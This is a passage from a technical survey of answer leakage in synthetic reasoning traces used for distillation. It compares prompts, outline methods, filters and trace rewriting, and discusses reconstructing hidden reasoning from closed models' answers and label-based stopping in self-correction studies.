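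Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write sets of traces with the correct answer in the prompt, varying only the accompanying instruction. They trained a student on each set and compared it with a student trained on blind traces. That baseline student scored 95.1% on MATH-500.

| Instruction | Student's accuracy | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reasoning that arrives at this answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
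| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral, "final-check" | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral, "out-of-band" | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Neither neutral prompt asks the model to argue towards the answer. The paper gives only their names, and their wording is in the released code. Judging by the names, one appears to give the model the answer to check a finished result, and the other to supply it separately from the problem.

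Asking first for a derivation removed nearly three-quarters of the penalty, and the neutral prompts removed almost all of it. Most of the harm therefore came from the request to reach the answer, and little from having it in the prompt. The remaining penalty may be slightly larger than the table shows, because the students in the neutral rows trained with a memory-saving variant of the recipe. A blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its one run, which would make the neutral penalties 2.5 and 1.9 points.

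The result may not hold for problems the model can't solve, which are the ones where developers most want to show the answer. Qwen3-8B could already solve the problems in this test, so under a neutral prompt it could reason as usual and use the answer as a check. On a problem it can't solve, the same behaviour would end in a wrong answer, which the correctness filter would reject. The traces that passed might then be mostly those in which the model relied on the answer. Lee and colleagues also report the instruction test only on MATH-500, where the original penalty was much smaller than on AIME.

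### Telling the model to hide the answer

Another common approach is to forbid the model to mention what it has seen, as in SkillFactory's "pretend you did not see this". Peng and colleagues tested two such prompts on chatbot queries paired with finished replies. One tells the model three times that its explanation must not state or hint at anything in the solution. The other also forbids any sign that the model has "peeked", and warns the model that it will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if it leaks.

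They scored the traces for lexical anchoring (overlap with the reply's vocabulary), trajectory anchoring (how much seeing the reply narrows the choice of each next token) and probabilistic anchoring (how predictable the trace makes the reply). They rescaled the scores in the table so that blind traces are near 0 and traces from a typical answer-conditioned prompt are near 50.

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
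|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the reply | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the reply, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the reply slightly reduced word overlap but raised trajectory anchoring by about five points. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. In that theory, trying not to think of a white bear makes people think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. A model told to avoid an answer may likewise have to keep track of it at every word.

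There is little evidence for this explanation. Trajectory anchoring rose by only about one point when Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen3-4B. An earlier measure, which the team discarded, showed a similar rise, but that rise disappeared after calibration. The team lists experiments that could confirm the mechanism, such as checking whether the model pays more attention to the reply when told to hide it, but has not run them.

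Training results are mixed too. Qwen3-8B scored higher on ArenaHard when trained on traces written under the threatening prompt than on those written under the plain prompt (52.8 versus 50.8), but lower on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations (33.0 versus 38.2). Hiding the reply is therefore not always worse than doing nothing, but it does not fix leakage.

### Why "derive first" helped and "hide it" didn't

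The derive-first prompt also tells the model to hold back the answer until the end, so the two findings seem to conflict. One difference is that the derive-first prompt asks the model to solve the problem, which gives it another way to produce the trace. The prompts that hide the reply add a prohibition but still ask the model to present a solution first and explain it afterwards. The plain prompt in that study also uses this order, so it is "neutral" only in that it doesn't forbid anything.

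The answers also differ in whether a model can reach them without looking. In the shop problem, it can derive the 6 on its own. A chatbot query has no single right reply, so a model that must arrive at a given reply, with its particular examples and order of points, has to keep consulting that reply regardless of its instructions.

Finally, the 4.3-point penalty is a loss of accuracy in a trained student, whereas the five-point rise is in a property of the traces. Nobody has measured trajectory anchoring on the derive-first traces, or trained students on mathematics traces written under a prohibition. Either experiment would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. For now, it seems reasonable to ask for a derivation when the answer is short and checkable, and to look for another method when the answer is a long text.

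### An outline before the trace

The method that Peng and colleagues propose, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has the model plan the trace before writing it.

1. The model reads the query and the finished reply, and writes an outline of 6 to 12 lines.
2. Each line starts with one of eight tags: planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching.
3. A marker shows whether the step needs much detail or little.
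4. A short phrase describes the operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5".
5. The model then writes the full trace, with one paragraph for each line of the outline.

For the shop problem, an outline might read: plan how to use the two totals; infer what the bill would be if every item were the cheaper one; infer how much one swap changes the bill; infer the number of swaps; evaluate the result against both totals. This outline contains no numbers, and someone who didn't know the answer could have written it.

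The reply stays in the prompt throughout, so the outline can't prevent leakage. Let *o* be the outline, *c* the trace, *q* the query and *a* the reply, and let *I* be the average number of bits that one text reveals about another. Then

*I*(*a*; *c* | *q*) ≤ *I*(*a*; *o* | *q*) + *I*(*a*; *c* | *q*, *o*).

The first term on the right is what the outline reveals about the reply. With eight tags, each tag carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the tags of a 12-line outline carry at most 36 bits. The phrases and the number of lines can reveal more. This is very little compared with the information in a long reply, but an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and takes fewer than 10 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out an outline that reveals the whole answer. The second term is what the trace reveals beyond the outline, and the argument puts no useful limit on it. In the shop problem, even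 if the outline leaks nothing, the model could still write a split into 30 and 24 dollars when filling it in.

Whether leakage falls therefore has to be measured. All three anchoring scores in the table fell, and the phrases in the outlines contained less of the reply's vocabulary than blind traces usually do. However, when the researchers kept the query and swapped in a different reply, the trace still changed nearly as much as it did under the plain prompt. One measure of change in content words fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

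### What students learned from outlined traces

Models often omit tags or put details of the reply into the outline. To get the format right more often, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter model to write outlines and traces, then used it to produce 100,000 examples. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after training on each kind of trace.

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
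|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | 58.1% | 70.0% |
| Plain prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5% | 33.3% |
| Hide the reply | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0% | 35.0% |
| Outline prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2% | 40.0% |
| Outlines from the fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6% | 44.2% |

Outlines helped on every test, but the student still lost more than a third of its original AIME score. With the best outlined traces, Qwen3-32B fell from 73.3% to 59.2% on AIME, although it gained about a point on GPQA-Diamond. A developer who cares about mathematics would have done better not to train these models on this chatbot data.

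Mixing the outline into the trace instead of finishing the outline first lowered the ArenaHard score from 59.5 to 52.2. Removing the tags lowered it from 59.5 to 55.8, and removing the phrases lowered it to 53.4.

The results for the fine-tuned writer are harder to interpret than those for the prompt alone. Under the training objective stated in the paper, the student learns to write the outline and the trace with the finished reply in its input, but it won't have that reply when it is used. The paper doesn't describe such a stage for the other students, so the format of the training examples may have changed along with the traces.

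The smaller test with 16,000 queries, described earlier, also included outlines. Its blind traces come from a strong model that answers each query normally, either in one attempt or by making three attempts and picking the one it judges best.

| Training traces | ArenaHard, Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher | ArenaHard, Kimi2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| One blind attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three blind attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
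| Plain prompt with the reply | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Outline prompt | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Outlines from the fine-tuned writer | 55.1 | 44.0 |

The outline prompt beat the best of three blind attempts by only 1.5 and 0.4 points on a benchmark of 750 requests. Part of that gain may come from better replies, because the outlined traces end in replies that a model had polished over several rounds. The evidence supports using outlines when a developer has good replies but no reasoning to go with them. It doesn't show that outlines beat a larger number of blind attempts.

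### Revealing one failed requirement at a time

A developer can also keep the answer hidden and reveal only what the last attempt got wrong. *Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about long documents that contain unfamiliar rules or facts. The writer first extracts the relevant passages and then answers. A separate judge has the correct answer and a list of about seven yes-or-no requirements for each question. If the attempt fails, the program adds one failed requirement to the writer's prompt, and the writer starts again. The hint ladder described earlier works on the same principle.

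They tested students on CL-Bench, where a task counts as solved only if the response meets every requirement. Qwen3.5-4B solved 9.1% of tasks before training, 8.6% after training on traces written with the answer in view, and 12.9% after training with the full method. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 3.0%, 2.7% and 7.6%. Training on the traces written with the answer in view didn't help either student, though the small drops could be chance.

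The gap between the two kinds of training overstates the benefit of hiding the answer, because the full method also adds the extraction step and selects the trace that best suits the student. When Jin and colleagues removed only the stage that hides the answer and checks each attempt, the first student's score fell from 12.9% to 11.1%. Even that drop reflects the loss of both the hiding and the checking. A requirement can also leak the answer if it says something like "gives the refund as 40 dollars".

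### Repairing traces that already exist

The simplest fix is to search for phrases that refer to the answer. *RoboPIN* (2026), a paper on robot reasoning, describes a filter for phrases such as "based on the provided answer". Like other phrase searches, it misses traces that use the answer without mentioning it. The same pipeline discards every trace with a hesitation such as "wait", on the grounds that the model has probably looked at the wrong object. That rule could be harmful in mathematics, where models that Kim and colleagues trained on traces without expressions of doubt lost accuracy even when no answer had leaked.

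Filtering by the position of the answer works better. Lee and colleagues split the 935 traces written under the most harmful instruction into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning and 497 that stated it later or never, then trained one student on each set. Problems whose answers appear early may be easier, so they also trained students on the blind traces for the same two groups of problems.

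| Problems | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438) | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| Answer stated later or never (497) | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The two blind students scored about the same, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference. Subtracting the small gap between them leaves a difference of 21.2 points in this run and an average of 16.9 over three runs. The student trained on early statements also failed to give a usable answer to 15.4% of the test problems, compared with 1.6% for the other student.

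Dropping the traces that state the answer early helps, since the student trained on the rest beat the 78.9% from the full set. But this removes nearly half the problems and still leaves a penalty of 8.6 points. The answer influences the remaining traces in ways that checking its position can't detect.

The next experiment kept all 438 early traces but deleted the line in each where the answer first appeared. The median cut was 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the trace. The student scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points, or 83%. It also scored higher than the student trained on the traces that had stated the answer late.

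Deleting the line that stated the answer early removed most of the loss. Because the rest of each trace stayed the same, this is strong evidence that stating the answer early is itself harmful. It also limits how much of the loss a lack of expressed doubt can explain, since the edited traces express doubt exactly as often as the originals, apart from any in the deleted line. Doubt may have seemed to matter more in Kim and colleagues' work because they gave their model a whole worked solution.

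Deleting a line suits problems with a short answer. It would be much harder for programming traces that copy from a reference solution, or for chatbot replies, which have no single line to remove.

### HEAL and the ratio of surprise to certainty

A filter can also check for sudden jumps. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a filter with a way of repairing failed attempts. Its teacher model, Qwen3-32B, works on 919 past AIME problems.

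1. The teacher writes 30 blind traces for each problem, and a correctness filter keeps the correct ones.
2. For problems with fewer than 15 correct traces, it writes 30 more with the answer in the prompt.
3. For problems with at most one correct blind trace, the program takes 10 failed attempts. It finds the largest rise in the teacher's uncertainty within the first third of each attempt, and cuts just before it.
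4. The teacher sees the answer and the kept text, and writes 20 continuations for each cut.
5. A filter scores every trace written with the answer in view and drops the worst 20%.
6. The student trains on blind traces first, then on a mixture that includes the hinted ones, and finally on a mixture that includes the repairs.

The filter gives each step of a trace the score

*R* = perplexity of the step / (−log P(answer after the step) + 0.01).

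Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A value of 8 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen each token from eight equally likely ones. A step scores high when it is surprising and leaves the answer almost certain. A trace's score is the highest score among its steps, excluding the last two, because even a good derivation states its result there.

Suppose "The customer bought 6 notebooks" has a perplexity of 8 and raises the probability of the correct answer to 90%. Its score is 8 / (0.105 + 0.01), or about 70. The opening that doesn't rely on the answer, which prices all 14 items as pens, might have a perplexity of 4 and leave the probability at 25%, for a score of about 3. REDIST's reader would have rated the jump to 6 as better, because it measured only how certain the answer became.

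A real insight can also be surprising and decisive, so the filter will sometimes discard good traces. GPT-5.4 audited 30 rejected traces and judged 13 acceptable. The audit still suggests that the filter removes more bad traces than good ones. After filtering, the number of traces with invalid reasoning or shortcuts fell from 5 to 2 in samples of 30 hinted traces, and from 8 to 3 in samples of 30 repairs. A sample of 30 blind traces had 1.

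Without the filter, the Qwen2.5-14B student's score fell from 54.0% to 42.1% on AIME 2024, but by only 1.6 to 4.2 points on the other four benchmarks. Removing the repairs or the staged training lowered the AIME 2024 score by almost the same amount. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about any one component.

The comparison with blind sampling is more informative. In one baseline, the teacher made 128 blind attempts per problem. In another, it could make up to 260 attempts on the hardest problems, to match HEAL's budget. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

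| Training data | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 25.1% | 60.9% |
| 30 blind attempts per problem | 49.3% | 35.2% | 63.1% |
| 128 blind attempts per problem | 50.8% | 36.4% | 63.7% |
| Blind attempts, same budget as HEAL | 51.1% | 36.5% | 63.7% |
| HEAL | 58.9% | 42.6% | 66.5% |

More than quadrupling the number of blind attempts added at most 1.5 points, while HEAL added between 3 and 10. Some of HEAL's gain came from the staged training, but without it the first student still averaged 54.7%, about 3.5 points above the blind baseline with the same budget. Even without the filter, the average was 54.2%.

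These results suggest that blind traces aren't always better. They don't contradict the matched experiment, where the student already solved nearly all the test problems and had a good blind trace for every training problem. In HEAL, a stronger teacher writes for weaker students, about 61% of the training traces are blind, and the answer is used only where blind attempts mostly fail. A version that makes the same cuts but resumes without the answer is still needed to show how much of the gain comes from a second chance at a promising attempt.

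### Which remedy to try first

For problems with checkable answers, the numbers support roughly this order.

1. Sample more blind traces. They cost Qwen3-8B nothing in accuracy, and they need no repair. The returns may fall off after about 30 attempts per problem, as they did for HEAL's teacher.
2. For the problems that remain, reveal less than the answer, such as one failed requirement or a short hint at the point where the attempt went wrong.
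3. If the answer has to be in the prompt, use a neutral instruction or ask for a derivation first. Don't ask for reasoning that reaches the answer, and don't rely on a request to hide it.
4. If the traces already exist, delete the line that first states the answer when it comes early. Dropping whole traces is a cruder repair.
5. Score what is left for surprising jumps, and compare it with a blind batch before training.

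For open-ended replies, which have no short answer to check or delete, an outline is the best-tested alternative to blind attempts. The third step in the order is the least certain, because the neutral prompts have been tried only on problems the model could already solve. A developer who uses them on harder problems should also train a second student without the resulting traces, and keep the traces only if the student trained with them is more accurate.

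## Training other models on rewritten traces

In the main experiment on leakage penalties, Qwen3-8B learned from traces it had written itself. Developers more often train a student model on traces written by another model, usually because they want a small model that is cheap to run. Traces written by a model that could see the answer may then harm the student. The student may also learn poorly from sound traces if the writer reasons in a way the student can't easily imitate.

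### Leakage damage in a second model

Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison with students that had not written the traces. The scores are for MATH-500.

| Writer | Student | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces | Penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 79.2% | 14.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 82.8% | 10.2 |
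| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.7% | 78.9% | 6.9 |

For the Qwen3-8B student, the penalties rank in the same order as the writers' differences in answer-first rate (20.8, 17.9 and 11.1 points). Three writers is a small sample, but the result suggests that the traces cause damage even when the student didn't write them. Trace length explains little of the damage. When Lee and colleagues cut GLM's blind traces to the length of its answer-conditioned ones, the student still scored 90.9%.

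The evidence for the smaller student is much weaker. Its penalties in three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points. The standard error of the average is about 5 points, so the true effect could be zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty depends on the writer's answer-first rates rather than the student's. But the relationship they found earlier, roughly one point of penalty per point of difference, would predict a penalty of around 20 points for this writer. Qwen3-1.7B also lost far more from its own answer-conditioned traces, falling to 59.8%.

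Results also depend on how often the writer uses the answer. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares several ways of generating traces for distillation. Averaged over three models, results got worse when every trace explained a supplied answer, but improved when explanations or corrections replaced only the wrong traces. Qwen3-8B had lost 4 points when wrong traces were replaced in a similar way, but it had little room to improve on MATH-500.

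Training on traces can lower accuracy even when they don't leak the answer, as the blind column of the table shows. Qwen3-1.7B scored 92.6% before training, 89.6% after training on its own blind traces, and 85.7% after training on the larger model's. The larger model's blind traces therefore lowered its score by about 7 points, as much as the average leakage penalty.

### Sound traces that small models learn badly from

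In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long traces with a lot of reflection, from QwQ-32B-Preview, with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared training on solutions from a large and a small model of the same family. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

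| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Li, Yue and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long ones. Among four Llama students, the better trace length changed from short to long between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The effect of the teacher's size is less clear, since only the smallest Qwen student scored more than a point lower with the larger teacher than with the smaller one. Gaps of a point mean little here because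 each student answered each question once, and solving one more of AIME's 30 problems raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

Some of the gap probably comes from student models that never finish reasoning. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces. The model had learned to keep reasoning but not when to stop.

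The effect of size may partly reflect knowledge, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter threshold also comes from models of early 2025. The later Qwen3-1.7B writes long traces and solves most of MATH-500.

Li, Yue and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no rewriting. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on a mix of one long trace for every four short ones, it scored 45.9%, higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8%.

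### Fitting the trace to the student

A developer can instead change the traces to suit the student. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) attributes the failures of small students to tokens that have a very low probability under the student model. Its method, reverse speculative decoding, lets the student reject such tokens while the teacher is generating the trace.

1. The teacher proposes the next token.
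2. The program looks up the student's probability for that token.
3. If the probability reaches a set threshold, the token stays.
4. Otherwise, the student's own choice of token goes in.
5. The teacher continues from the result.

The name comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to check.

Suppose the threshold is 1% and the trace for the shop problem has reached "The real bill is 12 dollars higher." The teacher proposes "Exchanging", but the student gives that token a probability of only 0.2%. The student's choice, "Swapping", replaces it, and the teacher continues the same argument. A veto can also do harm, because an unlikely token may begin a step the student needed to learn.

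The veto protects against leakage inconsistently. If the student finds eight notebook counts equally likely, it gives 6 a probability of 12.5%, so "The customer bought 6" passes. A three-digit AIME answer would fall below the threshold more often, but the student would then replace it with its own guess.

Other methods choose between finished traces. One selects corrections whose opening sentences are most probable to the student, and REDIST selects traces from which a copy of the student can recover the answer. The student's own traces are the most familiar to it, and *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that training on them worked markedly better than training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, although familiar text may contain little that is new to the student.

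*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with 11 teachers and 5 students. Each teacher wrote traces for 5,000 mathematics problems, and the team trained every student on every teacher's traces three times. Stronger teachers didn't always produce better students. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3% on the four test benchmarks and Qwen3-8B scored 82.5%, yet all five students did better with traces from Qwen3-8B. The best teacher also depended on the student. The largest student scored higher with traces from DeepSeek-R1 than with traces from Qwen3-8B (77.1% to 74.6%), while the smallest scored lower (29.6% to 34.2%).

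Familiarity alone predicted these results poorly. It is measured by average surprisal, which is −log *p* for a token with probability *p*, so more familiar traces have lower surprisal. For the Qwen2.5-7B student, traces from Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 and led to a score of 47.6%. Traces from Qwen3-8B were less familiar, at 0.65, but led to a higher score of 52.0%. Traces from GPT-OSS-20B were the least familiar of the three, at 1.36, and led to the lowest score, 42.7%.

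Yang and colleagues therefore combine surprisal with rank, the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens:

rank-surprisal ratio = sum of ranks / sum of surprisals.

Lower is better. These invented tokens show how the ratio works.

| Token | Student's probability | Surprisal | Rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the student would have written | 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Unusual, but among its top choices | 10% | 2.30 | 3 | 1.3 |
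| Foreign to the student | 0.05% | 7.60 | 200 | 26 |

The ratio favours text that the student would rarely write but could almost have written. For each student, it ranked the teachers in much the same order as the results of training did, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. The REDIST paper used this score, called RSR, for comparison.

A trace can fit well and still leak the answer. In the shop problem, the leaked 6 has a surprisal of 2.08 and a rank of 1, because no other number is more probable. Its ratio is therefore 0.48, which is better than that of any token in the table. One token hardly changes the ratio of a long trace, but the jump to 6 would not make the score worse. Yang and colleagues also tested only answer-blind traces, so the correlation may not hold for answer-conditioned ones. A developer has to check for leakage and fit separately.

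### Whether to remove backtracking

Rewriters often tidy a trace for a smaller student by deleting abandoned ideas, repeated checks and expressions of doubt. The learnability gap is one argument for doing this, and a study of mental-health tasks provides another. *MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen3-8B model called Mindora on traces rewritten into concise explanations without backtracking, then applied reinforcement learning. Without the rewriting step, Mindora's average rank across 13 datasets worsened from 4.92 to 11.62, the largest decline from removing any of the three steps tested.

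The ranks exaggerate the difference because many of the models had similar scores. Mindora's average score was 0.693 with rewriting and 0.647 without it. Rewriting helped on psychiatry exam questions and on naming patterns of distorted thinking. It made almost no difference to detecting mental-health conditions, and it made the model worse at choosing counselling strategies (0.402 with rewriting, 0.443 without). Most of these tasks involve labelling a short text, so they require little search. The rewriting also made the evidence for each judgement explicit, which may have helped more than removing the backtracking did.

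Evidence from mathematics and programming mostly points the other way. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) rewrote traces to keep them readable but make them poor training data. They deleted self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moved each intermediate conclusion in front of its reasoning. In a small survey, most readers found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. But a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the rewritten traces scored 46.88% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.17% for one trained on the originals. Smaller students also lost accuracy.

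The two changes happened together, so the harm can't be attributed to the missing self-talk alone. The reordering would turn part of the shop problem into "There were 6 swaps, because 12 ÷ 2 = 6." The student then has to produce the 6 before doing the division, much as it would after training on traces that state the answer first.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) tested an edit closer to simple tidying, deleting phrases such as "wait" and "but wait" from training traces, and concluded that reflection is essential to its models' reasoning. Dropping the longest traces also lowered performance significantly, although this left fewer examples to train on.

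Adding backtracking to traces can help student models even when the content is poor. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o, which is not a specialised reasoning model, solve problems in a prescribed style that marked each change of direction with a phrase like "Wait" or "What if". Students trained on these traces performed nearly as well as those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Even when the researchers altered the traces to reach wrong answers, students still outperformed the untrained models. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) finds that mixing in incorrect traces can help when data are scarce. Both results suggest that much of what students learn from long traces is how to organise their reasoning.

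| Change to the traces | Students | Tasks | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise rewriting without backtracking | 8 billion parameters | Mental-health judgements and exam questions | Better on average, worse on some tasks |
| Short traces instead of long ones | 0.5 to 3 billion | Mathematics | Better |
| Short traces instead of long ones | 7 to 70 billion | Mathematics | Worse |
| No self-talk, conclusions first | 1.5 to 32 billion | Mathematics, programming, science | Worse |
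| Backtracking phrases added | 3 to 32 billion | Mathematics, science | Better than no training |

Some of the disagreement comes from the teams' different baselines. Lippmann and Yang found that training on long traces raised Llama-3.2-3B's MATH-500 score by over 31 points compared with no training. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the same model did slightly better with short traces than with long ones. These findings are compatible, since a small student may learn a lot from long traces and still learn more from short ones.

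The task probably matters as much as size. Backtracking is useful when the first approach may fail, which is common in competition mathematics and rare when the model only has to pick a label. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this with a proof about a simplified reasoning task. In that task, supervised fine-tuning can leave a model needing exponentially more computation to find an answer, but training on traces with backtracking avoids this. In the experiments described earlier, mathematical reasoning also suffered without expressed doubt.

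Some reversals may be worth cutting, however. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. Isolated corrections near the start were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong traces more often had serious reversals clustered near the end. A rewriter could keep the early corrections and shorten the late clusters. But those clusters may just be a sign that the problem was too hard, so a developer would have to train students on both the original and the shortened traces to know whether the cuts help.

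### Rewriting traces so that they teach badly

Companies that sell access to a model may not want others to train on its output. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a language model rewrite a teacher's traces so that they would stay coherent and end in the right answer but be of little use for training. This is in effect a stress test of the correctness filter, because the rewriter had to preserve correctness but could degrade the traces in other ways.

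Training on the rewritten traces instead of the originals reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. With the most effective version of the rewriting, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The rewritten traces were still correct more often than the originals, because the rewriter fixed some of the teacher's mistakes. The teacher's accuracy, measured on the rewritten output, rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

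The student models in these tests had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the more capable ones were harmed more. Ma and colleagues suggest that capable students learn the corrupted patterns better. Running the traces through a paraphrasing program before training made the damage worse, apparently because it broke up the traces' structure further.

These figures show how far a trace's teaching value can fall while its final answer stays correct. They don't estimate how much damage a typical repair does, because an ordinary rewriter isn't trying to do harm. Still, a developer who buys or inherits rewritten traces should train a small student model on a sample before relying on them, even if every answer is correct.

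### Traces reconstructed from a closed model's answers

Many companies hide their models' reasoning and show only the answer and a short summary, partly to prevent distillation. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov show that a student model can still learn from these answers and summaries, using a method they call trace inversion.

One method starts by collecting traces and answers from an open model and having another model summarise each trace. An inversion model then learns to reproduce the full trace from the question, the summary and the answer. Given a closed model's summaries and answers, the inversion model writes a plausible trace for each. Finally, a student model trains on these reconstructed traces.

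In one test, the closed model was GPT-5.4 mini and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One inversion model learned from DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model, and the other from a weak 1.5-billion-parameter open model distilled from it. JEEBench contains science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam.

| Training text | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
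| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Weak open model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Reconstructions, using the weak open model | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Reconstructions, using DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |

Training on the reconstructions worked clearly better than training on the visible output they came from. It also beat training on the weak model's own traces by 10 to 12 points on the first two benchmarks. The method therefore helps developers most when they lack a strong open model, and its advantage largely disappears when DeepSeek-R1 is available. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, did better on R1's traces than on the reconstructions (59.6% versus 52.4% on MATH-500). Neither student improved at programming, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov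 attribute partly to the mathematical style of the reconstructions.

The inversion model has the answer in its input, but its traces do less harm than other answer-conditioned ones, possibly because of how it was trained. Its training examples are traces that the open model wrote from the question alone, so it learns which of those traces tend to go with a given answer. In the earlier notation, it learns to sample from the posterior π, which a model prompted with the answer doesn't do.

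In a second experiment that fits this account, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov treated DeepSeek-R1 as the closed model so that they could compare the reconstructions with its real traces, which averaged about 6,100 tokens. When they only prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write the missing reasoning, it produced about 1,000 tokens that barely resembled the original. After they trained it as an inversion model, it produced 5,000 to 6,000 tokens that overlapped much more with the original.

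The argument has limits, because an inversion model only approximates the posterior. It is least reliable on problems that the closed model can solve but the open one can't, since the inversion model's training data contain few or no correct derivations for such problems. It may then have to invent a path to the answer, as any other rewriter would.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov instead suggest that reconstructions help because they contain clean forward reasoning, without the dead ends in R1's real traces. When R1 stood in for the closed model and the inversion model had learned from R1's traces without summaries, a student trained on reconstructions scored higher than one trained on the real traces on MATH-500 (74.1% to 72.2%), but much lower on JEEBench (33.2% to 43.7%). The paper's sample reconstruction also still contains expressions of doubt and checks for other possibilities.

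The students also had more room to improve than Qwen3-8B did in the leakage experiments, so they could have improved overall even if leakage hurt them. Leakage might explain part of the 10-point deficit on JEEBench, or the deficit might come entirely from errors in the reconstructions. Measuring the answer-first rates of the real and reconstructed traces for the same questions would be a simple first step towards distinguishing these explanations.

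## Feedback that leaks the answer while a model is solving a problem

Answers can also leak outside training. Many systems let a model attempt a problem, give it feedback and ask it to try again. Researchers then compare its accuracy before and after the feedback. If the source of the feedback has the correct answer, part of the improvement may come from that answer, and the system won't get that part on questions nobody has answered yet.

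### The correct label as a stopping rule

In early work on self-correction, researchers asked models to review and revise their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that the reported gains depended on using the correct label to decide when to stop. A model kept revising only until its answer matched the label.

The model never sees the label, but this rule still helps it in two ways. First, it protects right answers from revision. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at first, and that a review fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If it reviews everything, it ends with 63 + 6 = 69 right answers, one fewer than it started with. If the rule limits review to the 30 wrong answers, it ends with 76, six more than it started with, even though it is no better at reviewing.

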